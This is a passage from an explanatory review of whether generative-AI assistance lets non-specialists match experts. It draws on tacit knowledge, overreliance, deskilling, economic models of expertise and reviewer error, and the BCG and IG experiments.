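# Whether AI-assisted productivity can substitute for expertise in professional and strategic work

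## What expertise is and what it would take to replace it

Generative AI systems produce text, code, charts and plans in response to requests in ordinary language. People use them to speed up work they already know how to do and to attempt work they never trained for, such as writing a legal summary, a piece of software or a business strategy. Economists, psychologists and education researchers have studied whether people who work this way can match trained specialists, whether they notice the system's mistakes, and what happens to their own skills. The answers depend a good deal on what expertise is.

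Suppose the manager of a chain of gyms, who has no statistical training, wants to know whether the company's phone app keeps members from cancelling. She gives an AI system the records of 10,000 members, and an hour later she has a twelve-page report with charts, margins of error and a recommendation. Of the 4,000 members with the app, 10% cancelled last year, compared with 20% of the 6,000 without it. According to the report, the app halves cancellations, and the company should pay to promote it.

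The cancellation figures are correct, but the conclusion is wrong. Suppose that members who visit every week cancel at a rate of 5% and occasional visitors at 25%, whether or not they have the app. Suppose also that regulars are more likely to install it, so they make up 3,000 of the 4,000 app users but only 1,500 of the other 6,000 members. Then 150 + 250 = 400 app users and 75 + 1,125 = 1,200 other members would cancel, which gives exactly the rates in the report even though the app has no effect. A statistician would have asked early on how members came to have the app, because people who choose something tend to differ from people who don't.

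So the AI did a good deal of a statistician's labour. Whether it replaced the statistician is another matter.

### The parts of expertise

Expertise is the ability, built through training and practice, to do a class of tasks well, judge the result and handle unusual cases. A specialist is someone who does the kind of task in question as their job. An outsider is a professional who attempts a task from another occupation, and a novice is anyone who knows little about the task, however senior they are elsewhere. The gym manager is both an outsider to statistics and a novice at it.

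Economists often define expertise more narrowly. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) treat it as a worker's capability to perform specific tasks, and they stress that it limits entry to an occupation, because someone who cannot do one of the tasks cannot enter. *Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) adopts an account by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, in which becoming an expert takes recognition by others as well as individual accomplishment.

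A statistician in the manager's place would have done the analysis, which is the part the AI took over. Before that, she would have framed the problem by turning "is the app working?" into "what would these same members have done without it?" She would have judged the result and distrusted an effect that large. She would have handled exceptions, such as a branch that closed in March and whose members all show up as cancellations. She would also have answered for the work by defending it to the finance director and taking the blame if it was wrong.

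Someone can have one of these parts without the others. In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) distinguish framing a task before the AI starts from judging its output and steering it towards something better. They propose that later steering cannot fix a badly framed task, because the user then has no sound standard to judge by. The gym report is consistent with this, since more rounds of polishing would have given the manager nicer charts of the wrong comparison. They also propose that judging depends on knowledge of the field and so carries over to new fields less readily than framing does. Both ideas are still hypotheses. Their trial used simulated learners and mainly addressed whether the skills can vary separately.

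In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people responsible for rare failures while removing the everyday work that kept them able to handle those failures. Trifonov and Levit (2026) build on that argument in *The generative paradox*, adding that formal authority over a decision does not establish competence to make it. The gym manager, for example, has the authority to approve the report but no good grounds for doing so.

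### Tacit knowledge

Part of what a specialist contributes is tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person has but cannot fully state. In the standard example, laboratories in several places were trying around 1970 to copy the TEA laser, a new Canadian gas laser. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the technique spread among them. He later recalled in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* (2021) that the journals carried very good information on how to build the device, yet nobody who worked only from the articles got one to fire.

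Builders who had only a circuit diagram of the laser would put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and the electrical properties of a long lead stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. They had seen it done that way, and often did not know that it mattered.

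For decades tacit knowledge looked like a firm limit on automation, because programmers could only automate what somebody could spell out. As the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi put it in 1966, "we know more than we can tell." In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) write that modern AI has arguably overcome this limit, because it learns unstated rules from examples, much as an apprentice does. They add that the system mostly cannot explain those rules to people either. An outsider can therefore benefit from a tacit skill without acquiring any of it.

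The argument holds only for what the examples contain. A model trained on the laser articles of 1970 would presumably have put the capacitor on the bench too. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) cites a 2021 hospital study that supports this. The study covered five machine-learning tools, all with high reported accuracy. None met expectations in practice, because the developers had trained and scored them on labels that left out some of the doctors' know-how.

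### Three tests

There are three separate things one might mean by saying that AI has replaced an expert, and each suggests a test.

1. The output test: is the work as good as a specialist's?
2. The checking test: can the user find the errors in it?
3. The removal test: does the ability remain when the tool is gone?

Assisted work by a non-specialist reaches parity, and so passes the output test, when it is as good as a specialist's by a stated measure. The result depends on which measure is used, and graders who scored the gym report for clarity and correct arithmetic might well have passed it.

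Suppose the AI system also gets the visit logs, compares regulars with regulars and occasional visitors with occasional visitors, and correctly finds that the app has no effect. Statisticians would rate that report as highly as their own, so the manager fairly passes the output test. But she fails two other tests, even though the report contains no mistakes. If given both the sound and unsound reports, she could not tell which was sound, and without the tool she could produce neither.

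Until fairly recently, as *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) observes, output tracked competence closely, so a novice's essay read like one. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, makes the same point about university mathematics, where examiners never cared much about the answer to an integral and marked it because that was an easy way to check understanding. When a machine can supply the answer, even a correct one is no longer evidence that the student understands.

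Failing the checking test is called overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output that the person should have rejected. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, which psychologists were studying long before modern AI. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), which covers small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes a real case similar to the gym manager's. A partner in a supplies firm used AI to help write a joint proposal in an area where the partners had "no deep experience or understanding", and felt that they had contributed far more than many people with experience could. The same interviews also included the worry that a person working outside their own field cannot review the AI's output.

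A layperson can still question a confident result. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) suggests asking under what conditions the result holds, what would change the number, how it is most likely to be wrong, and what the analysis deliberately left out. The gym manager could have asked the AI system all of these questions, and the last might have revealed the missing visit logs, but she would still have had to judge the answers.

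The removal test separates assisted performance from unassisted competence. Assisted performance is the quality and speed of a person's work while using AI, and unassisted competence is what the same person can do, explain or check without it. An essay in Social Europe proposes that public institutions regularly measure the gap between the two as a "dependency index", and says that almost none do.

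### When failure matters, and the calculator

People who think these worries overblown usually bring up the calculator. Few adults could do long division quickly by hand, and nobody minds.

Calculator users often fail to check answers too, so the comparison is better than it first looks. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the answers on certain problems. For 1994 minus 1942, it showed 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem re-entered the calculation or overrode the answer, and only 8 of 109 did on a harder division problem. When the researchers raised the error to 120% in a second study, 53 of 87 users reacted on the subtraction but only 16 of 110 on the division. Students with a better grasp of numbers were more likely to become suspicious, but no less likely to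 use the calculator. The chance of a gift card for good performance did not make students more suspicious.

Calculators are safe, then, mainly because their answers are correct. Real ones do not add 15%, so the remaining risk is user error, and schools teach a simple check for that. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* gives the example of 4271.3 × 289.6. A pupil who first rounds this to 4000 × 300 expects about 1.2 million, and will know they pressed a wrong key if the display shows 123,000. The foundation reads the research as showing that calculators help pupils, provided teachers teach mental methods alongside them.

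Osano thinks generative AI differs from a calculator in two ways. A calculator cannot set up a model or write a proof, so students still had to learn everything beyond the arithmetic. It also works only within its domain, whereas generative AI can give fluent but wrong answers without any sign that it has reached the limits of what it does well. Osano is writing about students, but both points apply to the gym manager, who left the choice of comparison to AI along with the arithmetic.

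Still, a failed test is not always a loss. The manager's job is running gyms, and if she never needs to do statistics unaided, the removal test is irrelevant to her, much as it is to the adult who has forgotten long division. Trifonov and Levit likewise see little harm in delegating transcription or routine calculation when that is not the skill at stake. Her failure on the checking test is more serious, because the company is about to spend money on her conclusion and nobody else will review it. It would matter much less if a statistician were reviewing the report, or if the company were running a cheap trial at two branches instead of a national campaign.

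It would also matter less if the AI system were better than any statistician. Autor and Thompson recall that in chess and Go, teams of a human and a machine briefly outperformed either alone, until the machines improved and the human partner stopped being useful. The same may happen in some professional tasks, which would weaken the case for having a human check the work. But someone has to establish that a given task is one of them, and an outsider is poorly equipped to do that.

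The removal test matters more for an organisation. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, describe a company whose accountants had relied on automated software until they could no longer carry out one of their accounting processes without it. The company then switched to a less automated package, which threw the work into disorder.

### Losing a skill and never gaining one

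Those accountants suffered deskilling, meaning that a skill they already had declined through lack of practice. A trainee who lets AI do the work that would have taught her the job fails to acquire the skill in the first place, which Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) call "never-skilling" in *When AI performs, what remains?* Neither term describes the gym manager, who had no statistical skill to lose and was not trying to gain any.

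Trifonov and Levit point out that deskilling and failure to acquire skill require different evidence. A researcher must compare people with their own earlier selves to show deskilling, and with similar people who learned another way to show a failure to acquire skill. Someone who does only as well without AI as she did before has not lost skill, even if her AI-assisted work has improved enormously. Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" differently, to include cases where a job comes to require less skill, which can happen without anyone losing skill.

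Productivity, or output per hour, also differs from competence. The manager went from producing no statistical reports to producing one in an hour, and her productivity rose by the same amount whether or not the report was sound.

AI can also narrow the gap between people by helping weaker performers more (levelling), or widen it by helping stronger performers more (amplification). Crowston and Bolici, who call amplification a multiplier effect, expect levelling where the prompts are ready-made and the results are easy to assess, and amplification where users have to write the requests and then evaluate and edit the results. Economic models, including *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), can also produce amplification from differences in how well workers verify AI output.

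### Why the date of the model matters

In 2023 the gym manager would have pasted a table into a chatbot, read the answer, and asked again. Crowston and Bolici describe this loop, in which the user assesses the task, writes a prompt, evaluates the result, and then accepts it, edits it or tries again. Each round would have given her a chance to notice something odd.

In 2026 she can give the whole job to an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a many-step task with little direction along the way. It might find the visit logs, merge them with the membership file, discard incomplete records and return a finished report. That report is more likely to be right than anything she could have got in 2023. But if the agent discarded the wrong records, the mistake happened many steps before the final report, and she would have to know to look for it there. Her role has shifted from doing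 the work to steering and verifying it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) also describes this shift happening as agents take on more of a task.

Researchers use the term "capability frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks a given model does well and tasks it does badly. This boundary moves with every new model, and published experiments lag behind. Riva and colleagues finished their literature search in October 2026, but their table of main studies gives versions for only two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024.

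Some older results are more relevant to current models than others. If outsiders with a 2023 chatbot fell short of specialists, that is weak evidence that they would fall short today. It is harder to dismiss a result from the same year if it showed people accepting wrong answers without noticing, because the weakness lay partly in the people. A better model makes fewer errors for them to miss, but it probably also gives them less reason to check.

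## What theory predicts about machine help and human skill

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and who gets the job

Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of the routine work of two kinds of American clerk. Accounting clerks no longer had to record every transaction and reconcile bank statements by hand, and inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices and compile stock lists. But the two jobs changed in opposite ways. Autor and Thompson estimate that the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of stock and inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

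Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that take training, such as working out why two sets of figures disagree. Inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing, which nearly anyone can do.

Autor and Thompson's model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do every task at or below her own level and none above it, and each person in an occupation must do all of its tasks that machines don't. If automation removes the easy tasks, the job requires more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If automation removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. These changes are all relative to the rest of the economy. Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations and found both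 patterns.

The employment prediction is more open to dispute. If each accounting clerk does more work and firms want only a limited amount of bookkeeping, firms need fewer clerks, however many people qualify. Autor and Thompson exclude this outcome by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price, though they grant that the alternative is plausible. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI and jobs* that most theories of this kind compare one settled state of the economy with another and leave out the unemployment and retraining in between.

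For someone attempting another profession's work, the hopeful case is that of the inventory clerk, where the machine takes over the hard part and people without that expertise can enter the job. But in the model, once a machine does a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. That is reasonable for a computer looking up prices, but it fits poorly when a system is sometimes wrong and someone has to check its output. If checking requires the old expertise, the barrier to entry remains.

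### Passing hard problems up

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano published a model in which both acquiring knowledge and asking someone who has it are costly. Workers don't know in advance how hard a problem is, so they try each one, solve what they can and pass the rest to an expert, who therefore spends time on exceptions. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simplifies this model and adds generative AI, along with the time people spend checking and correcting its answers.

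Suppose problems are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* solves a share *x* of them and asks an expert about the other 1 − *x*. Each question takes *t* units of the expert's time, so the firm needs (1 − *x*)*t* experts per worker. A worker's wage is *w* + ½*kx*², where *w* pays for time and *k* sets the premium for knowledge, so an expert who knows everything earns *w* + ½*k*. The firm raises *x* until a little more knowledge costs as much as the expert time it saves, which happens at *kx* = (*w* + ½*k*)*t*. So when each question takes less expert time, the firm hires workers who know less.

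With values from one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations (*k* = 0.8, *w* = 0.25, *t* = 0.8), workers solve 65% of problems alone, and the firm needs 28 experts for every 100 workers.

Now suppose AI answers the workers' questions instead of the expert. The workers can't judge answers to problems beyond their own knowledge, so an expert reviews each piece of AI-guided work and steps in when it is wrong. If a review takes 0.3 units of time and the AI errs on 10% of questions, each question takes 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.38 units of expert time, down from 0.8. The firm responds by hiring workers who can solve only 31% of problems alone. If the AI can handle problems up to a difficulty of 0.8, the firm then needs 35 experts per 100 workers, up from 28. The firm still gains because its workers are cheaper. The need for experts drops below 28 per 100 workers only once the AI can handle about 96% of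 the difficulty range.

Workers need less knowledge if checking the AI's work takes less time or its error rate falls, but an AI that can handle harder problems does not reduce the requirement any further. Hiring a slightly less knowledgeable worker moves a few more problems onto the AI, and each takes the same time to review however many harder problems the AI could also handle.

If the AI makes the expert faster instead, the expert still supplies the answer but uses AI to look things up and write a draft. When the AI is wrong, the expert has to do the job without it, so the tool is worth having only if the share of time it saves exceeds its error rate. In this case, gains in capability matter at every level. With the same 10% error rate, a tool that cuts answering time by 40% lets the firm hire workers who solve 46% of problems alone, with 31 experts per 100 workers. With an 80% cut, the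 firm can hire workers who solve 20% alone, with 19 experts per 100 workers.

In both cases, people who know less can do the job as long as an expert supports them. Xu and colleagues get the opposite result when AI takes over workers' routine tasks and the workers check its output. Firms then want fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because a junior has to understand everything the AI produces. On this theory, whether AI opens a job to outsiders depends heavily on who checks the AI's output.

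Who gains most also depends on whether the AI can work alone. Using the same kind of hierarchy, Ide and Talamàs (2023) find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their routine work. In their model, AI that can also do the work itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can use it for routine work, and total output is higher than with advice-only AI. The least knowledgeable lose if such an AI is only about as good as they are, but gain if it is good enough to advise them too. By this reasoning, the move from chatbots to agents shifts the gains towards people who already know a lot.

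### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Xu and colleagues assume that review catches every AI error. Real reviewers miss some, and they also "correct" answers that were right. A small formula shows how much that matters. Let *p* be the share of tasks the AI gets right, *d* the share of its errors that a reviewer catches and repairs, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. The share of tasks that end up wrong is then

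(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *pf*

The first term is the AI's errors that slip through, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

In an example with invented numbers, an expert catches 80% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers (*d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.01), while a novice catches 20% and spoils 5% (*d* = 0.2, *f* = 0.05). If the AI gets 90 of 100 tasks right, the expert repairs 8 of the 10 errors and spoils 0.9 right answers, leaving 2.9 errors. The novice repairs 2 errors and spoils 4.5 right answers, leaving 12.5 errors.

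| Errors left per 100 tasks (invented numbers) | AI right on 90% | AI right on 99% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 1 |
| Expert review | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Novice review | 12.5 | 5.75 |

The novice's review increases errors in both columns, and with the better AI even the expert's review does slightly more harm than good. Without review, the error share is 1 − *p*. With review, it is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *pf*, which is smaller only if (1 − *p*)*d* > *pf*, meaning that the reviewer repairs more errors than she introduces. This requires the AI's accuracy to be below *d*/(*d* + *f*), which is 98.8% for this expert and 80% for this novice.

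The invented expert may be better at checking AI output than real experts are. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's judgements of teaching videos and asked experts to verify them. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct judgements. Flagging an error doesn't fix it, but if every flagged error were fixed and every false alarm ruined a correct judgement, review by these experts would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 81% of the time.

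The example holds *d* and *f* fixed as the AI improves, but both could change. A sensible expert who knows that the AI is right 99% of the time will override it only when she is sure. If that lowers *d* to 0.6 and *f* to 0.002, she leaves 0.6 errors per 100 and is useful again. But her attention may also slip. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. A firm might then rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its reviewers attentive.

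*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a reviewer should spend checking an AI's draft for errors. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to fix, but leads to a loss of 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI errs on more than about 0.85% of drafts. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows the true error rate spends less time checking as the AI improves, so errors still get through in about 0.85% of drafts. Better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until checking is no longer worthwhile. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can finish about 12 minutes sooner per task and still lose 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra errors.

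Somebody also has to find out which side of the threshold the AI is on. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence requires checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no errors in any of them. The result is only as reliable as the person checking, and the novice described above would miss four out of five errors.

The formula leaves out the cost of each error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it, recommending review when the expected loss from accepting an answer is greater than the cost of review plus the expected loss from errors that remain. If the expert's review costs $20 a task and removes a net 7.1 errors per 100 tasks with the 90% AI, it pays when an error costs more than about $280. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. With the 99% AI, she fixes 0.8 errors per 100 tasks and introduces 0.99, but she still does far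 more good than harm if she fixes misplaced decimal points in bids and introduces only wording errors in cover letters.

The formula also omits the choice of problem. It covers only the work done after someone has decided what the task is, so a reviewer who checked the gym report's figures against the manager's request would have found nothing to fix.

### The practice that automation removes

A reviewer's *d* usually comes from years of doing the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) worried that automation was taking this practice away from operators in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. But skills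 decay without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching may now be an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge, like manual skill, fades without use. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, so classroom teaching without practice won't replace it. She suspected that the automated plants of her day ran well because former manual operators were watching them. The next generation of operators would not have those skills.

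Watching a machine for errors is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could concentrate on a display where little happened for no more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask an operator whether the machine's decisions are right if the firm installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

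She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training has to teach general strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Only part of this carries over to office work. A lawyer reviewing an AI-drafted contract can take an afternoon, whereas a plant operator may have minutes, and reading a document is less numbing than watching a dial. The argument about knowledge carries over better. Autor and Thompson's model assumes that workers arrive with a fixed level of expertise, so removing the easy tasks just frees them for the hard ones. But if people learn to do the hard tasks by doing the easy ones, the accounting clerk's good outcome lasts only as long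 as the supply of people who learned that way.

### Who pays for training

Recent economic models address that supply problem. Firms have always had a reason not to train people in general skills, because a rival can hire them away afterwards. Garicano's essay *The AI Becker problem*, named after the economist Gary Becker, describes the usual solution, in which juniors do useful work while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour to recover the cost of training her before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm can no longer recover the cost this way.

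Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models training as a bargain between a senior and a junior. AI raises the minimum a junior must know to be useful, because she has to outperform it. It may also make a fully trained person more productive. The outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end the career path altogether.

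Suppose a junior who just beats the AI produces $100,000 a year and a fully trained colleague produces $300,000. The ratio is 3, and training is safe. If better AI raises the first figure to $150,000, the trained colleague has to produce about $408,000 for training to stay safe. Luis Rayo calls this a race in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), and the model does not predict which side will win. The article also describes possible ways to rescue an apprenticeship that is losing the race. Trainees could agree to lower pay after they qualify, governments could subsidise training, or universities could train students beyond the AI's level before they start work.

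Training can deteriorate even if firms hire as many juniors as ever. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents a model in which each novice works beside an expert and ends up with that expert's level of skill. Novices would pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings and can't accept a wage below zero, so they can offer only their labour. When machines take over some of the routine work, the best experts need fewer novices. The remaining novices go to weaker experts, who can now afford to operate. Output rises at once, but more of the next generation learns from weaker experts, and growth can slow. The effect reverses if automation saves the best experts enough supervision time that they expand and take on more novices in total.

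*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating entry-level work removes the jobs that train people to verify the AI later, a problem it calls the "missing junior loop". It warns against relying on a second AI to do the checking, because AIs with similar designs will tend to make the same mistakes. In terms of the formula, the second AI might have a high *d* on average but a low *d* on the errors the first is most likely to make. This objection is weaker if the second AI is built differently or can test the answer directly, for example by running the code.

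All these models assume that expert knowledge keeps adding something to what AI can do alone. If it stops doing so in some field, losing apprenticeships there does much less harm. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) notes that evidence on whether AI is already reducing junior hiring is mixed. Ide's model implies that head counts would not capture all of the damage. To measure the rest, researchers would have to track which firms and mentors juniors end up with.

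## Experiments that match AI-assisted outsiders against specialists

To test whether outsiders with AI can match specialists, researchers have to give both groups the same task and have the results graded. Most experiments on AI and productivity include no specialists. Researchers give AI to half of a group of workers and compare the two halves, which shows how much the tool helps those workers but not how close they come to specialists. For a meta-analysis of 45 papers, Coupé chose studies of how introducing generative AI affects the quantity and quality of work, which can be measured without specialists.

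*Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 453 college-educated professionals completed writing tasks, half of them with access to ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time on average, and the quality of their work rose by 18%. The gap between weaker and stronger performers also narrowed. But everyone wrote for their own occupation, so the experiment had no outsiders, and it had no separate group of specialists for comparison.

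AI can narrow the gap between non-specialists without bringing any of them up to a specialist's level. Suppose a statistician marks gym managers' reports out of 10. Without AI the weakest manager scores 2 and the best scores 4, and with AI they score 5 and 5.5. AI shrinks the gap between them from 2 points to 0.5, but if the statistician's own reports earn an 8, the best manager is still 2.5 points short. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger questions a different inference, that narrower performance gaps mean less economic inequality, which many readers have drawn from Noy and Zhang's results and from a study of customer-support agents.

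### Consultants doing data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues compared consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with the firm's data scientists. In March and April 2024, they gave data science tasks to the consultants, more than 60% of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. Half of the consultants could use ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4, and the other half could use Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Both groups first had 15 to 20 minutes of training in their own tools. Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 487 finished the experiment. The benchmark was the performance of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

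Each consultant drew two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write Python code to clean and merge two messy files of customers and orders, then find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples will take out a mortgage, interpret some charts and work out some probabilities.
- **Prediction:** use past results of international football matches to measure how predictable each match was.

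BCG's data scientists and researchers at OpenAI designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would offer useful guidance but get the answers wrong on its own. A consultant who just copied its answers would fail.

| Points relative to the data scientists' average | Coding | Statistics | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants without ChatGPT | −63 | −32 | −43 |
| Consultants with ChatGPT | −14 | −12 | −26 |
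| Competent coders with ChatGPT | −5 | −5 | −20 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 or 18 on prediction, depending on the statistical model. That closed about 78% of the gap with the data scientists on coding, 62% on statistics and 40% on prediction.

The consultants scored 14 points lower than the data scientists on coding, but only about 30 data scientists appear in that comparison, so the data fit anything from a deficit of 30 points to a lead of 2. That range is too wide to support Wiles and colleagues' claim that the consultants did just as well. On statistics the gap was slightly smaller, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out parity. Consultants earned coding points for each correct step, but only five with ChatGPT, and none without it, got the whole task right in the time allowed.

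The 26-point gap on the prediction task is probably somewhat exaggerated because of how the answers were scored. There was no single correct answer, so the researchers scored each consultant by the distance to the nearest data scientist's answer. Under that rule, every data scientist in the benchmark matches at least one answer perfectly, their own. A 45th data scientist who used a different but sensible method would presumably have lost points too. ChatGPT did improve the consultants' choice of method, as those who had it were 15 percentage points more likely to select machine-learning methods and apply them properly (BCG, 2024).

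How much ChatGPT helped coders and non-coders depended on the task. On statistics, consultants who had never coded gained 31 points from ChatGPT, about twice as much as competent coders. On prediction, competent coders gained 27 points, while those who had never coded gained 9, a gain that could easily be chance. The samples are too small to be sure the prediction pattern is real. If it is, ChatGPT narrowed the gap between the two groups on statistics and widened it on prediction, among the same pool of consultants.

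Two features of the design favored the consultants. The data scientists worked without AI, and they would probably have scored higher with it. The coding task also came with detailed instructions on how to treat missing values, junk and duplicates, so the consultants did not have to decide this themselves. The researchers included the instructions to test whether people could write working code, separately from whether they knew what the code should do.

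After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python and how likely three coin tosses are to all come up heads. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better overall than those who hadn't. This is a weak test of learning, since it followed a few hours of work under time pressure, and the comparison group had spent those hours looking things up for themselves. Still, the consultants who came close to data scientists' scores on coding with ChatGPT had not learned measurably more data science than those who worked without it.

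Using ChatGPT also made people overestimate it more. The researchers asked consultants how likely GPT-4 was to solve each of seven problems. It could not solve four of them, including choosing the best move in noughts and crosses and splitting a bill between people who had ordered different things. Consultants without ChatGPT gave it a 65% to 75% chance on those four, and consultants who had just spent hours using it put the chance 5 to 10 percentage points higher. Perhaps they generalised from the help they had received. But overconfidence did little damage to the work itself, since people who overrated GPT-4 before the experiment still gained a great deal from using it.

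BCG asked whether generative AI can help workers expand their capabilities and answered with "an unequivocal yes". Wiles and colleagues, several of whom worked for BCG, conclude that consultants using AI are "not interchangeable" with data scientists. Both statements fit the results, because the consultants could do far more than before but still fell short of the data scientists, especially when they had to choose a method.

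### The wall at IG

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at IG Group, a British online trading firm, that compared how well three groups of employees wrote articles for the company's website. The 78 participants were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, 26 marketing specialists who did not, and 40 software developers and data scientists with no marketing background. Each person first planned an article, with an outline, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly gave some participants an AI tool built for IG. The company helped design the experiment in 2024, and its executives graded the results from 1 to 5.

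| Average grade | Web analysts | Marketers | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | about 3.4 |

Both groups of outsiders matched the web analysts who had AI on outlines and beat those who didn't. On articles, the marketers again matched the analysts who had AI, but the technologists scored about half a point lower. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the technologists' articles 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026) gives 3.42 as the grade with AI. By either figure, AI made almost no difference to the quality of their articles. Across all the groups, it cut writing time from 87 minutes to 22 and planning time from 63 minutes to 23.

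Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the pattern by "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's occupation is from the knowledge the task requires. Marketers had never written these articles, but they knew what a good one looked like, so they could improve the AI's draft. The technologists lacked that knowledge, and Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, describe how some of them made drafts worse. They treated the article like technical documentation, cut the sales language and the lines inviting readers to sign up or buy, and shortened it below the length that suits search engines. One data scientist admitted to not understanding the AI's suggestions and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

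The interviews suggest another explanation. According to Harvard Business Review, many technologists simply pasted in what the AI gave them. Bojinov, one of the researchers, told the workplace publication Charter that people in an unfamiliar field "are just performing at the baseline of the model". If the technologists handed in the draft more or less untouched, then 3.4 is roughly what the tool could score alone, and the marketers' expertise added half a point. If the draft was worth 3.9 and the technologists' edits made it worse, IG would have done better to publish the draft unedited. Both may have happened, with different people. Grading the unedited draft alongside the finished articles would show how much each explanation contributes.

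The graders' standard matters here too. IG's executives think a data scientist who prefers short, plain articles is wrong about what sells trading accounts, though that preference is not wrong for writing in general.

The sample is very small for such a broad conclusion. If the researchers split each group evenly, only six web analysts wrote with AI, alongside 13 marketers and 20 technologists. If individual grades typically varied by 0.6 points around their group's average, the margin of error on the difference between analysts and marketers would be about 0.6 points either way. The marketers' apparent match with the analysts could therefore hide a shortfall as large as the technologists'. The evidence is stronger that near outsiders (the marketers) did better than distant ones (the technologists), because that comparison includes more people in each group.

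### One person against two at Procter & Gamble

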